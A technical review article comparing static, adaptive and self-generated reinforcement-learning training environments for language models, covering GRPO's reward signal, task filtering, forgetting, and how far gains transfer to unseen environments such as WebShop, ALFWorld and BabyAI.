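# Static and Dynamic Training Environments for Reinforcement Learning on Language Models, and Whether the Gains Transfer to Unseen Tasks

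## What makes a training environment static or dynamic?

In reinforcement learning on a language model, the model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and a training algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The environment is the program that poses the tasks, responds to what the model does and scores the result. Environments have become a large expense for AI developers. In a post for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year.

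A static environment draws on the same mix of tasks throughout training. A dynamic environment changes the mix as the model improves, or builds tasks from text the model has written. Experiments can test whether models learn more in dynamic environments and whether the gains transfer to unseen tasks, but the results are hard to compare because researchers use the same terms differently. Some use "environment" for what others call a "task", and "unseen" can mean anything from a new list of numbers to unfamiliar software.

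### One pass through the training loop

Array sorting is a convenient example, also used in *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026). The environment picks an array (a list of numbers), such as 7, 2, 9, 4, and prompts the model to put it in ascending order. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Because a language model draws each word from a probability distribution, one rollout might end in 2, 4, 7, 9 and another at the same task in 2, 4, 9, 7. The verifier, the part of the environment that decides whether an attempt succeeded, runs an ordinary sorting program on the array and compares the result with the model's answer. It returns a reward, perhaps 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make higher-reward rollouts more likely, the environment picks another array, and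 the cycle repeats for hundreds of steps.

Some environments train a large model on tasks, such as sorting an array, that it does badly and a few lines of code do perfectly. Nobody needs the model's output, but the hope is that the model picks up habits of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking its work, that help on other tasks. This is why the environment may run code but the model may not. Zeng and colleagues compare this training to teaching a pupil long multiplication even though calculators exist.

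The mathematics is short. Call the model the policy, π, a rule for choosing outputs that depends on weights θ. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write the goal as making the expected reward as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

Here τ is a rollout and R(τ) its reward, between 0 and 1. Each update moves the weights a small distance α uphill, θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), and the slope is

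∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | u, sₜ)]

where u is the task instruction, aₜ the model's action at turn t, and sₜ everything that has happened in the rollout before it. Each term in the sum is the change in weights that would make one action more likely, and the reward decides how much that change counts. Like many others, Xi and colleagues use a refinement, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same task.

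In practice, J averages over tasks as well as rollouts, so it depends on the distribution from which the environment draws its tasks. Changing that distribution changes what the training optimises, even if the model, algorithm and scoring rule stay the same.

A sorting task ends after one answer, but many environments involve several steps. In a simulated web shop, for example, the model searches, reads the results, clicks, and reads again. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an environment as a system with hidden states, a set of permitted actions, rules for how actions change the state, partial observations that go back to the model, and a reward. The training loop stays the same, but a rollout is now a chain of actions and observations. In Xi and colleagues' set-up, the reward arrives only at the end of that chain.

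### The three parts of an environment

For tasks that end in a single answer, Zeng and colleagues define an environment as an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. In the sorting case, the template is the instruction with a blank where the array goes. The generator is a program that draws the array's length and numbers at random and fills in the blank. Raising the difficulty setting, d, makes the array longer. They choose difficulty settings so that anyone who can solve the harder version can also solve the easier one. For example, a model that can sort any array of eleven numbers can sort any array of ten, since adding a very small number to the front of the shorter array turns it into an array of eleven.

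The verifier does not need the answer in advance. For a Sudoku puzzle, it only has to check that the completed grid obeys the rules, which is far less work than solving the puzzle, and it can accept any valid solution if there are several. An environment can therefore score tasks that its builder has no practical way to solve.

Projects differ in what they count as one environment. *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts each concrete task separately, so paying a month's approved invoices and escalating the overdue ones in the same software are two environments. By this count, it has 5,465 environments across 223 applications. Zeng and colleagues count all array sorting as one environment, and have 400 environments that can each generate unlimited problems. Barber and Denain found no settled usage in the industry either. The broader unit is more useful for studying transfer, because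 sorting a new array and solving a new kind of problem are very different tests, and a count of concrete tasks doesn't distinguish between them.

### What the next task depends on

Write Dₜ for the distribution of tasks at training step t. The useful thing to ask about any environment is what Dₜ depends on.

In a static environment, the distribution of tasks stays the same regardless of what the model learns. For example, a generator that draws the parameter d evenly from 0 to 20 at the start of training still does so at the end.

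In an adaptive environment, Dₜ depends on the model's measured success or on a diagnosis of its weaknesses. For example, the system of Zeng and colleagues moves on to longer arrays once the model gets at least 90 percent of the longest current ones right. Two models of different ability will therefore soon face different tasks. But the system's generator receives only a success rate from the model, and a person wrote the program that produces the tasks.

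In a self-generated environment, Dₜ depends on what the model, or a partner trained alongside it, has already written. A proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them, and a single model may play both roles. For example, a proposer might start with arrays of numbers, move on to lists of words, and then to sorting words by their last letter, with each task building on earlier ones. Two models with the same success rate can therefore face different tasks because their histories differ, and a mistake in an early task can carry over into later ones. Zeng and colleagues prefer hand-built generators partly because a model may write a faulty problem or a faulty verifier for it. Builders of self-generated environments can use a data gate to filter proposed tasks before they enter the training pool.

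"Dynamic" covers both adaptive and self-generated environments. Li and colleagues instead classify changing environments by what changes: the internal parameters of a simulated world, the difficulty of the tasks, or the range of scenarios. This works well for cataloguing environments but is less helpful for explaining what a model learns. For example, the range of scenarios can widen on a schedule, in response to the model's failures, or because the model wrote the new scenarios, and there is no reason to expect the same result from all three.

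Some cases are borderline. For example, a generator that can produce unlimited arrays is static if its settings are fixed, because the probability of each kind of array stays the same, even though the model may never see the same array twice.

Reordering and filtering are harder to classify as static or dynamic. Suppose a developer has 10,000 mathematics problems and at each step picks those that the current model solves about half the time, or throws out those on which every attempt earned the same reward. Dₜ then responds to the model's success, but the selection adds no new tasks, even once the model has mastered all 10,000. This is adaptive selection from a static pool, and crediting its results to environments that make new tasks would be misleading. A preset schedule is even less adaptive. In one experiment, Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard before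 training and trained the model on the easy ones first, switching to the hard ones regardless of how the model was doing.

An environment described as "self-evolving" can still be static for the model that trains in it. Jiang and colleagues use the term for LegoEnv's environments. A teacher model attempts each one eight times, and when every attempt fails, a diagnostic agent looks for the cause and repairs the faulty component. One round of this raised the share of solvable environments from 71.6 to 88.3 percent. Because these repairs respond to the teacher's failures and happen while the environments are being built, a different model that later trains on the finished collection trains in a static environment.

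### Five levels of "unseen"

A test on unseen tasks can depart from training in at least five ways.

| Level | What is new at test time | In the sorting example |
|---|---|---|
| New instances | Tasks from the same generator at the same settings | Arrays of familiar length that never came up in training |
| New difficulty | Settings outside the training range | Arrays twice as long |
| New environment | A different template, generator and verifier | Multiplying two integers |
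| New scaffold | The software around the model | The same arrays, with the answer sent through a tool |
| Outside benchmark | A test that other people built for their own purposes | Competition mathematics |

Tests on new instances or difficulty levels in the training environment are held-in, and tests in environments kept out of training are held-out. Both use tasks the model has not seen, but the gains can differ greatly. When Xi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only the easier tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store, its score on the harder WebShop tasks rose by 60.1 points. When they trained the same model on all of WebShop and tested it in four other environments, its score rose by an average of 4.75 points.

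The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the software that presents observations to the model, lists its tools and carries out its actions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the card game Hanabi under three scaffolds. The first gives the model little more than the bare state of the game. The second adds a list of what each hidden card could still be and asks the model to calculate probabilities. The third removes that list and has the model keep its own notes from turn to turn. The rules were the same under all three, but two strong models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 3.7 points lower (out of 25) with their own notes than with the supplied list.

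Training under a single scaffold can make a model depend on it. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that come to rely on how the training scaffold orders past messages, or on its cues for when to reflect and when to stop. *Orchard* (2026) discusses two software-repair models, Scale-SWE and OpenSWE-32B, with reported success rates of 64.0 and 62.4 percent on the standard test SWE-bench Verified. Under Kimi-CLI, a scaffold absent from their training, the failures included a lower rate of successful repairs and a catastrophic breakdown in output format. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained under one scaffold still improved under two others, by 3.3 and 4.6 points, but training under all three raised those gains to 9.5 and 20.3 points. The training combined imitation of worked examples with reinforcement learning, so the figures do not isolate the effect of reinforcement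 learning.

An outside benchmark usually differs from the training environment in subject, format and length at once, and sometimes in scaffold. A gain on one is good evidence that something general has improved, but it gives little idea of what, and the model may not improve on other benchmarks. After Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on Hanabi moves, its win rate in a cooperative number-guessing game rose from 61 to 73 percent, but the share of AIME 2025 mathematics competition problems it solved at least once in ten tries stayed at 73.3 percent.

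Success at one level also does not guarantee success at the level below. The software-repair models did well on a public benchmark but poorly when the interface changed. A claim that training "transfers to unseen tasks" therefore means little unless it specifies the level. Zeng and colleagues do this well by reporting separate results for new problems from the training environment, 2,500 problems from 50 environments kept out of training, and six outside benchmarks.

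### Earlier work with game-playing agents

Most of these distinctions are older than reinforcement learning on language models. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced 16 video games in which a program lays out each stage at random, so that an agent can train on some stages and be tested on others. Agents strongly overfitted to small training sets and needed as many as 10,000 stages to close the gap between training and test performance. Agents trained on a fixed sequence of stages became competent at the first several, but when the order was made random, their performance showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. All of these environments were static in the sense used here, even those with an endless supply of stages.

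Environments designed to suit the learner came soon after. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) trained a maze-builder whose reward was regret, the score of a second agent minus the learner's score. An impossible maze gives the builder no reward because both agents fail, so the builder does best with mazes that are solvable but still too hard for the learner. The resulting agents solved two hard human-designed mazes in 40 and 18 percent of trials, while agents trained on random layouts solved neither. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) left the generator unchanged and replayed the levels from which the agent seemed to have the most left to learn. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) combined the two approaches, using one teacher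 to build levels and another to choose among them. Estimating what a learner is ready for has remained difficult. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) cites later work suggesting that such estimates can favour tasks that are too hard.

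## Why might changing tasks teach a model more than a fixed set?

The main argument for changing tasks is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from tasks it always solves or never solves. As the model improves, it masters more of a fixed set, so more of its attempts are wasted. Repeated practice on the same problems may also lead it to memorise them. An environment that tracks the model's results can also concentrate on its weak points.

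### The signal in a group of attempts

Older methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) train a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one, since it compares each attempt only with the others in its group, all at the same task. An attempt i with reward rᵢ has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

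where mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. This number takes the place of the plain reward R(τ) in the slope formula given earlier. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the model tries to sort an array eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If it succeeds seven times, each correct attempt has an advantage of only 0.38, while the single wrong one has −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The rewards then don't change the weights, even though the attempts took as much computing to generate as any others.

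However, many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself, as in the formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). That penalty doesn't depend on the advantage, so when all attempts get the same reward, it still pulls the model back towards the copy, but this teaches the model nothing about the task.

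How often does a group give a signal? If the model solves a task with probability p, and the eight attempts are independent, all of them succeed with probability p⁸ and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Chance of solving the task, p | Mixed groups with 8 attempts | Informative tasks in a batch of 256 | Mixed groups with 16 attempts |
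|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 20 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 146 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 254 | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 146 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 20 | 15% |

Tasks that the model solves about half the time also produce larger updates. In a group where a share m of the attempts succeeds, the average size of the advantage is 2√(m(1 − m)), which is 1 when four of eight attempts succeed and 0.66 when seven do. The gap would be wider if the advantages were not divided by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this division raises the advantages in groups where nearly all attempts have the same outcome.

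The waste is large in practice. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports the share of mixed groups, those with both successful and failed attempts, over the first 200 steps of training, with 256 tasks per step and eight attempts at each. The share was about 34 percent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which failed every attempt on just over three-fifths of its tasks. For larger models it was 44 to 49 percent, and more of their wasted groups had eight successful attempts.

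### How a fixed set runs out of signal

If a model solves every task in a fixed set half the time, about 254 tasks in a batch of 256 are informative. As the model improves, that number falls to 146 when it solves each task 90 percent of the time and to 20 at 99 percent, but each step still needs 2,048 attempts.

Tasks in real sets vary in difficulty, so the decline is slower. Some tasks that were too hard at the start become learnable, and for a time these can replace the ones that have become too easy. But a fixed set has a hardest task, and once the model has mastered every task it can learn there, any that remain are too hard for it.

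*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of tasks the model solved on every attempt kept rising during training. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through the MATH training set, a standard collection of competition problems. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0 to 64.3 percent.

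An endless supply of tasks does not solve this problem if the generator's settings are fixed. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model to sort arrays with the difficulty setting fixed between 0 and 1, the share of informative tasks eventually fell to zero. With much wider fixed ranges, the share stayed above zero but well below that of an adaptive environment, because most arrays were too easy or too hard for the model at any given time. Designers who fix the range therefore have to guess how much the model will improve.

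Running out of signal is acceptable if the model has mastered every task that matters. The argument for harder tasks holds only if there is more to learn and the fixed set doesn't contain it.

### Memorisation and weak points

A long training run on a finite set has to repeat tasks. Because the verifier usually checks only the final answer, the model earns the same reward for recalling an answer as for working it out. On the tenth pass over the array 7, 2, 9, 4, the model can raise its reward by making the output 2, 4, 7, 9 more likely, whether or not it gets better at sorting. A generator that keeps drawing new arrays prevents the model from relying on remembered answers. Cobbe and colleagues found that game-playing agents overfitted to small sets of stages in a similar way.

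Chen and colleagues' results fit this account. After the fifth pass, their model's success rate on the training problems rose from 68.69 to 77.06 percent, while its score on separate test problems stayed at about 72 percent. On two other mathematics benchmarks, its average score on a single try rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent between the fifth and twentieth passes, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Later training made the model more consistent on familiar problems and narrowed the range of solutions it produced.

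But there was no matching run on fresh problems, so the plateau could reflect a limit of the model or the algorithm. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested repetition more directly. They varied how many training examples were unique while keeping the total number and the mix of difficulties constant. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm on unseen problems from the same source, but at 100 repetitions the model clearly overfitted. The memorisation argument is therefore sound, but it applies to very heavy repetition, which many training runs never reach.

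The third argument is that a changing environment can shift practice from tasks the model already does well to those it does badly. Suppose a model sorts positive numbers reliably but often misplaces negative ones, and only 2 percent of the arrays in a fixed set contain negative numbers. An environment that detects this weakness could put negative numbers in half the arrays, giving the model 25 times as much relevant practice for the same number of attempts.

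Models do have uneven abilities of this kind. Zeng and colleagues trained models on 256 environments at once and let the difficulty of each rise separately. After 400 steps, the top difficulty level ranged from 0 in some environments to 12 in others. The levels aren't on a common scale, since one step up means a longer array in one environment and a larger formula in another, which makes it even harder to choose a single fixed setting for all of them. A low success rate shows that the model struggles in an environment, but not why. Identifying the cause, such as trouble with negative numbers, requires some form of diagnosis, which can be wrong.

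### Filtering a fixed set

Developers can deal with uninformative tasks without making new ones. DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which draws more tasks than it needs, has the model attempt each one several times, and discards those on which all attempts succeed or all fail. It keeps drawing until the batch is full of tasks with mixed results. When the developers added this to a 32-billion-parameter model's training, its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50. They added it last, after several other changes, so its effect alone may differ from eight points. But the training set was fixed, so the gain shows that developers can recover some of the benefit of matched difficulty by choosing better from the same tasks.

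Filtering also changes the order of training without anyone planning it. *ReNCE* (2026) explains that a task too hard now may pass the filter later, so the model moves from easier to harder problems as it improves. ReNCE did better with a stricter filter that kept only tasks on which at least half the attempts failed.

Filtering requires extra attempts, because the model must try a task before the filter can reject it. If the model solves each task 99 percent of the time, it has to try about 13 tasks, eight times each, to find one with both successes and failures. Filling a batch with 256 such tasks would take around 26,500 attempts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids some of these attempts by predicting each task's difficulty beforehand. DAPO's developers argue that the extra attempts need not slow training much, since a few very long answers typically account for most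 of the waiting time. They found that the filtered run reached the same performance sooner.

The gain doesn't always appear. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling increased the resources needed for training without improving accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the filter may remove a task's correct answers and leave only the bad ones. That doesn't fit DAPO's published rule, which discards whole groups, but the result is still a reason not to assume that more mixed groups always improve scores.

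The filter also tends to discard the hardest tasks. With a fixed number of attempts, a task that the model solves once in a hundred tries usually looks unsolvable. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training towards a narrow band of medium difficulty, and proposes varying the number of attempts by task. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that wider exploration, including more attempts per task, cut the rate of uninformative groups by 17 percent. Adding attempts also works on a fixed set, though the extra attempts take a lot of compute.

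These methods add no new tasks, but they make better use of a fixed set until the model has nothing left to learn from it. A fair test of an adaptive environment should therefore compare it with a well-filtered fixed set.

### What the model may forget

When an environment moves on to harder tasks, the model stops practising the easier ones. Zeng and colleagues cap the width of the difficulty range, so once the top level rises far enough, the bottom level rises too. Their harder tasks contain the easier ones, which should limit how much the model forgets. In other environments, a model might learn a method for hard problems and misapply it to easy ones.

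Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*, describe a case of this. After a model had trained on progressively harder problems, many of them about sums, it treated an unrelated problem as a sum and got it wrong, though it had used the right method earlier. They also give a mathematical account. Suppose each task t has its own ideal weights θₜ*, and the error on it grows with the squared distance from them. Training that ends on the hardest task, T, leaves the weights near θ_T*, and the remaining error on an earlier task is roughly

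(Lₜ / 2) · ‖θ_T* − θₜ*‖²

where Lₜ measures how steeply the error rises. This is above zero whenever the two sets of ideal weights differ. The formula assumes a much simpler error surface than a language model's, so it shows why forgetting can happen but not how much to expect. In their experiments it was small. Average accuracy at the end of the sequence was 0.5 to 2.4 percent lower, in relative terms, than accuracy measured just after each stage. A penalty on changing the weights that mattered most for earlier stages removed the loss.

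Reinforcement learning may be less prone to forgetting than other kinds of training. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares it, on the same new tasks, with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers. Scores on unrelated earlier benchmarks barely changed as the model learned through reinforcement learning.

A fixed set also doesn't prevent forgetting. A mastered task produces no reward signal, but updates from other tasks still change the weights that the model uses to solve it. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) rechecked tasks on which every attempt had once succeeded, and in 269 of 1,275 checks, some attempts now failed. They then devoted about 2 percent of training to reviewing mastered tasks, without increasing the number of attempts. The average score on eight tests of reasoning about images was 3.81 points higher than with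 ordinary GRPO and 3.44 points higher than with DAPO.

A fixed set has a modest advantage here because it returns to every task on the next pass. A task that the model has begun to forget produces mixed groups again, which help the model relearn it. An environment that has stopped using a task can't detect that the model is forgetting it. Some methods for fixed sets also give up this advantage. The recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) permanently removes any task that the model solves at least 90 percent of the time. That recipe slightly outperformed most versions with one component taken out, so removing tasks isn't always very harmful. But the results of Qin and colleagues suggest that an adaptive environment should keep a small share of old tasks.

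### Difficulty, freshness and variety

A task can be the right difficulty and still not be worth learning. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at sorting long arrays and half the time at following an arbitrary rule about where to put commas. Both tasks give GRPO an equally strong training signal, but only learning to sort is likely to help with other problems.

*CompassPlay* (2026) puts this point in mathematical terms. Let g be the slope of the model's error on a training task and g_ref the slope of its error on the problems that the developer cares about. A small training step of size η reduces the second error by about

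η · ⟨g, g_ref⟩

The inner product ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is positive if the two slopes point in similar directions, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if practice on the task makes the model worse at the target problems. A task's difficulty affects whether there is a signal to learn from, but doesn't determine which way the slope points. In CompassPlay's experiments, rewarding a task-writing model for aligning the two slopes worked better than rewarding it for difficulty alone.

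A mixed group doesn't guarantee that the model will master the task, either. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that problems a model failed to learn still produced mixed groups on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable problems. The best difficulty also depends on the goal. Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, which plain GRPO cannot do. They found that this increased the number of difficult benchmark problems the model could solve at least once in 256 tries, while training on problems with higher success rates reduced it.

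Most dynamic environments also change several things at once. *TRON* (2026), a system for training models to reason about images, replaces a fixed dataset with environments that generate new problems and raise the difficulty as training goes on. Zeng and colleagues do the same across 400 kinds of problems. If such a system beats a fixed dataset, the cause could be matched difficulty, fresh tasks, or a greater variety of tasks, and each would produce a different pattern of scores.

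| What changes | New tasks in the training environments (held-in) | Environments kept out of training (held-out) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched difficulty | Faster gains, and a higher final score if the fixed set would have run out of useful tasks | Gains only as far as the practised skill is useful elsewhere |
| Fresh tasks | Little difference at first, then a growing advantage once the fixed set has repeated many times | Avoids losses from overfitting, with little benefit before then |
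| Greater variety | The same or lower scores in any one environment, since each gets less practice | Higher scores, if the environments share useful skills |

Matching task difficulty to the model's ability affects how quickly the model learns from an environment, but this is no particular reason to expect a larger share of the gain to transfer. If the held-in score rises by 20 points instead of 10, the held-out score may rise too, but perhaps only because the model has learned more of the same skill. With enough compute, a fixed set with a wide range of difficulties should produce the same gain, unless even its hardest tasks become too easy for the model.

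The clearest sign that fresh tasks help would be a smaller gap between a model's scores on its training tasks and its scores on new tasks of the same kind. Held-in tests that reuse the training tasks can miss this, because a model that has memorised those tasks will score better than one that has not. Fresh tasks from one generator also don't show the model a different kind of problem, so a model could sort a million different arrays without ever having to multiply two numbers.

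Variety makes narrow tricks less useful. A habit that helps only with sorting earns little reward when sorting is one environment in 256, while checking each step may earn reward in many of them. Of the three changes, only variety gives a direct reason to expect better transfer to new environments. It doesn't require tasks that respond to the model, so a developer can build a broad collection and leave it fixed.

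Fresh tasks and matched difficulty can be separated. A generator with fixed settings supplies fresh tasks without matching their difficulty to the model, while selecting from a fixed pool can match difficulty without supplying fresh tasks. *Prompt replay* (2026) took the second approach, reusing problems that the model solved about half the time. Scores rose faster early in training, but with heavy reuse they levelled off sooner and ended about the same as in ordinary training. In that experiment, matching difficulty without fresh tasks saved time but did not produce a better model.

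## How far do gains from fixed environments carry over to unseen ones?

Most arguments for changing tasks concern how fast a model learns in its training environment. For unseen environments, a dynamic environment is useful only if it improves performance more than a fixed one does, so the gains from fixed environments need to be measured first. Xi and colleagues provide the fullest measurement for models that act over several turns. They trained models in each of five fixed environments and tested every trained model in all five.

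### Five environments, each tested against the others

The models were the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Besides WebShop, the simulated store, the environments were SearchQA, where the model answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items from a recipe; ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores; and BabyAI, a grid world where the model walks to objects and picks them up. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are averaged over eight attempts at each test task, which reduces random variation from sampling but not from differences between training runs.

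Within an environment, skills carried over well from one difficulty to another. Xi and colleagues classed tasks as easy or hard by how well the untrained 7B model did on them. Training on easy WebShop tasks raised that model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, the 60.1-point gain mentioned earlier. Training on hard tasks raised it to 81.4, so training on easy tasks gave 94 percent of the gain from training on hard ones. In SearchQA, the figure was 64 percent. Part of what the model learns is probably how to operate the environment, which is the same for easy and hard tasks. For example, after training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model's average number of turns fell from 10.76 to 4.19.

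Between environments, far less carried over. The table gives the change in the 7B model's score, in points, after training in one environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average of the four unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.91 | +2.09 | +7.12 | −2.43 | +12.21 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +18.48 | +14.93 | +1.62 | −9.81 | +13.33 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +9.71 | +1.00 | +47.25 | +4.94 | +10.95 | +6.65 |
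| ALFWorld | +5.72 | −1.60 | +2.50 | +65.44 | +5.91 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | −18.34 | −1.78 | +5.62 | +1.57 | +21.79 | −3.23 |

The average gain in unseen environments was 3.44 points for the 7B model and 3.32 for the 3B model, against 41.5 and 50.7 points in the training environment. For WebShop and the 7B model, the share carried over is

4.75 / 57.91 ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent.

But that share is a poor way to compare environments. For SearchQA it is 40 percent, mainly because the model gained so little in SearchQA. The gain in points is a better measure, but it depends heavily on which environments serve as the test. Every model improved in BabyAI, whatever it had trained on, and without BabyAI as a test the 7B average falls from 3.44 to 1.65. When ALFWorld or SearchQA was the test, the average change was slightly negative. Someone who trained a model in a new dynamic environment and tested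 it only in BabyAI could report a gain of ten points that an ordinary static environment would also have produced.

The largest gain, from SearchQA to WebShop, may have come from better searching and reading. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search bar and then pick from irrelevant results. After SearchQA training, it searched for the key details and picked out what it needed from long pages. The model trained on ALFWorld did not develop this habit. In SearchQA, it repeated nearly identical searches until it failed. Xi and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld and SearchQA are hard to transfer to because they accept only exactly valid actions and give little feedback. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action. Xi and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the feedback.

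### The BabyAI failure and its disputed cause

Training in BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every turn. From reading transcripts, Xi and colleagues argue that the model came to depend on this list, got worse at long chains of reasoning, and then failed to produce valid actions where no list was available.

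In a report for a Stanford course, students tested a similar explanation and found evidence against it. They trained the 3B model in BabyAI twice, once with the list at every turn and once with only a few fixed examples of how to write an action. Both versions improved by about five points, from 27.3 percent to 32.1 and 32.3. When the students removed the list at test time, the model trained with it lost 4.8 points and the untrained model lost 8.5, so training with the list had, if anything, made the model less reliant on it. In ALFWorld, both trained models stayed at the untrained model's 1.3 percent, and supplying a BabyAI-style list made no difference.

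This is good evidence against a strong dependence on the list within BabyAI, but it does not settle what happened in WebShop. The students used the smaller model and did not test it in WebShop, so they did not reproduce the collapse. A score of 1.3 percent is one game in 80, so a harmful effect could hardly have lowered it. They also trained each version only once, and their gain in BabyAI was a fifth of the 24.72 points that Xi and colleagues obtained with the same model.

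Some of Xi and colleagues' results also fit poorly with their explanation. The 3B model trained with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36 while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.19 to 4.50. A general dependence on lists should have lowered both scores. Large losses also occurred when the training environments didn't list valid actions at each turn. For example, a 7B model trained in ALFWorld and then in WebShop scored 49.65 in BabyAI, compared with 67.00 for the untrained model.

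The students propose that BabyAI instead teaches a simple strategy of heading for the nearest plausible object and acting on it. In one ALFWorld game where the task was to heat an apple, the trained model looked in the fridge, found no apple, picked up a potato and spent the remaining turns trying to heat and cool it. That strategy would also work badly in WebShop, where the first plausible product is often wrong. But this explanation also comes from reading transcripts, and it does not account for the smaller model's improvement in WebShop. A decisive test would repeat the students' comparison with the 7B model and measure performance in WebShop.

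### Training in several environments

A developer who wants a model to work in several environments can train it in all of them. Xi and colleagues took 7B models that had finished training in one environment and trained them in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. Forgetting was mostly mild, with the score in the first environment falling by 2.0 points on average and by 9.25 at worst, in TextCraft after SearchQA. A model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 86.32 in WebShop, down from 86.50, and 82.50 in TextCraft, slightly above the 80.88 of a model trained only there.

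Models that trained in WebShop or SearchQA second always scored lower there than models trained in that environment alone. They scored between 80.35 and 84.33 on WebShop, against 86.50, and between 38.84 and 44.66 on SearchQA, against 46.12. Xi and colleagues' summary that the second stage matches or exceeds training in that environment alone is therefore generous.

Training in a second environment also did little for environments the model had not trained in. In the published scores, the average gain over the untrained model in the three remaining environments was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in only one environment. The order of training mattered in some cases. The model scored 15.63 points higher in TextCraft after training in BabyAI and then SearchQA than after the reverse order. Xi and colleagues think this is because BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives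 very little, so starting with BabyAI takes the model from easy to hard.

These pairs also help to show when BabyAI training does harm. After BabyAI training, the WebShop score of a model first trained in TextCraft fell from 38.30 to 23.00. The score fell only from 47.07 to 44.36 for a model first trained in SearchQA, and hardly at all for one first trained in WebShop itself. BabyAI training seems to displace searching skills that the model has picked up incidentally, but not those it has practised.

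Finally, they trained models in all five environments, either one after another or with the tasks mixed together. The two methods gave similar results, though ALFWorld and SearchQA skills faded more over the long sequences. Mixed training gave good scores in all five environments, but the models had trained in every one of them, so those scores cannot show transfer. Testing whether the variety from a much larger number of environments would help with unseen ones requires different experiments.

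### Larger models

Models of 3 and 7 billion parameters are small by current standards. Surge AI reports better transfer with much larger models in two studies, both using environments it built. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, which has 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional computer-parts retailer. Its success rate on new tasks from the same environment rose by 11.39 points, from 25.37 to 36.76 percent. On three outside benchmarks, it rose by 4.5 points for calling software functions, 7.4 for retail customer service and 6.8 for long tasks with many tools, an average of 6.2. The retail gain is the least surprising because that benchmark is similar in subject to the training tasks.

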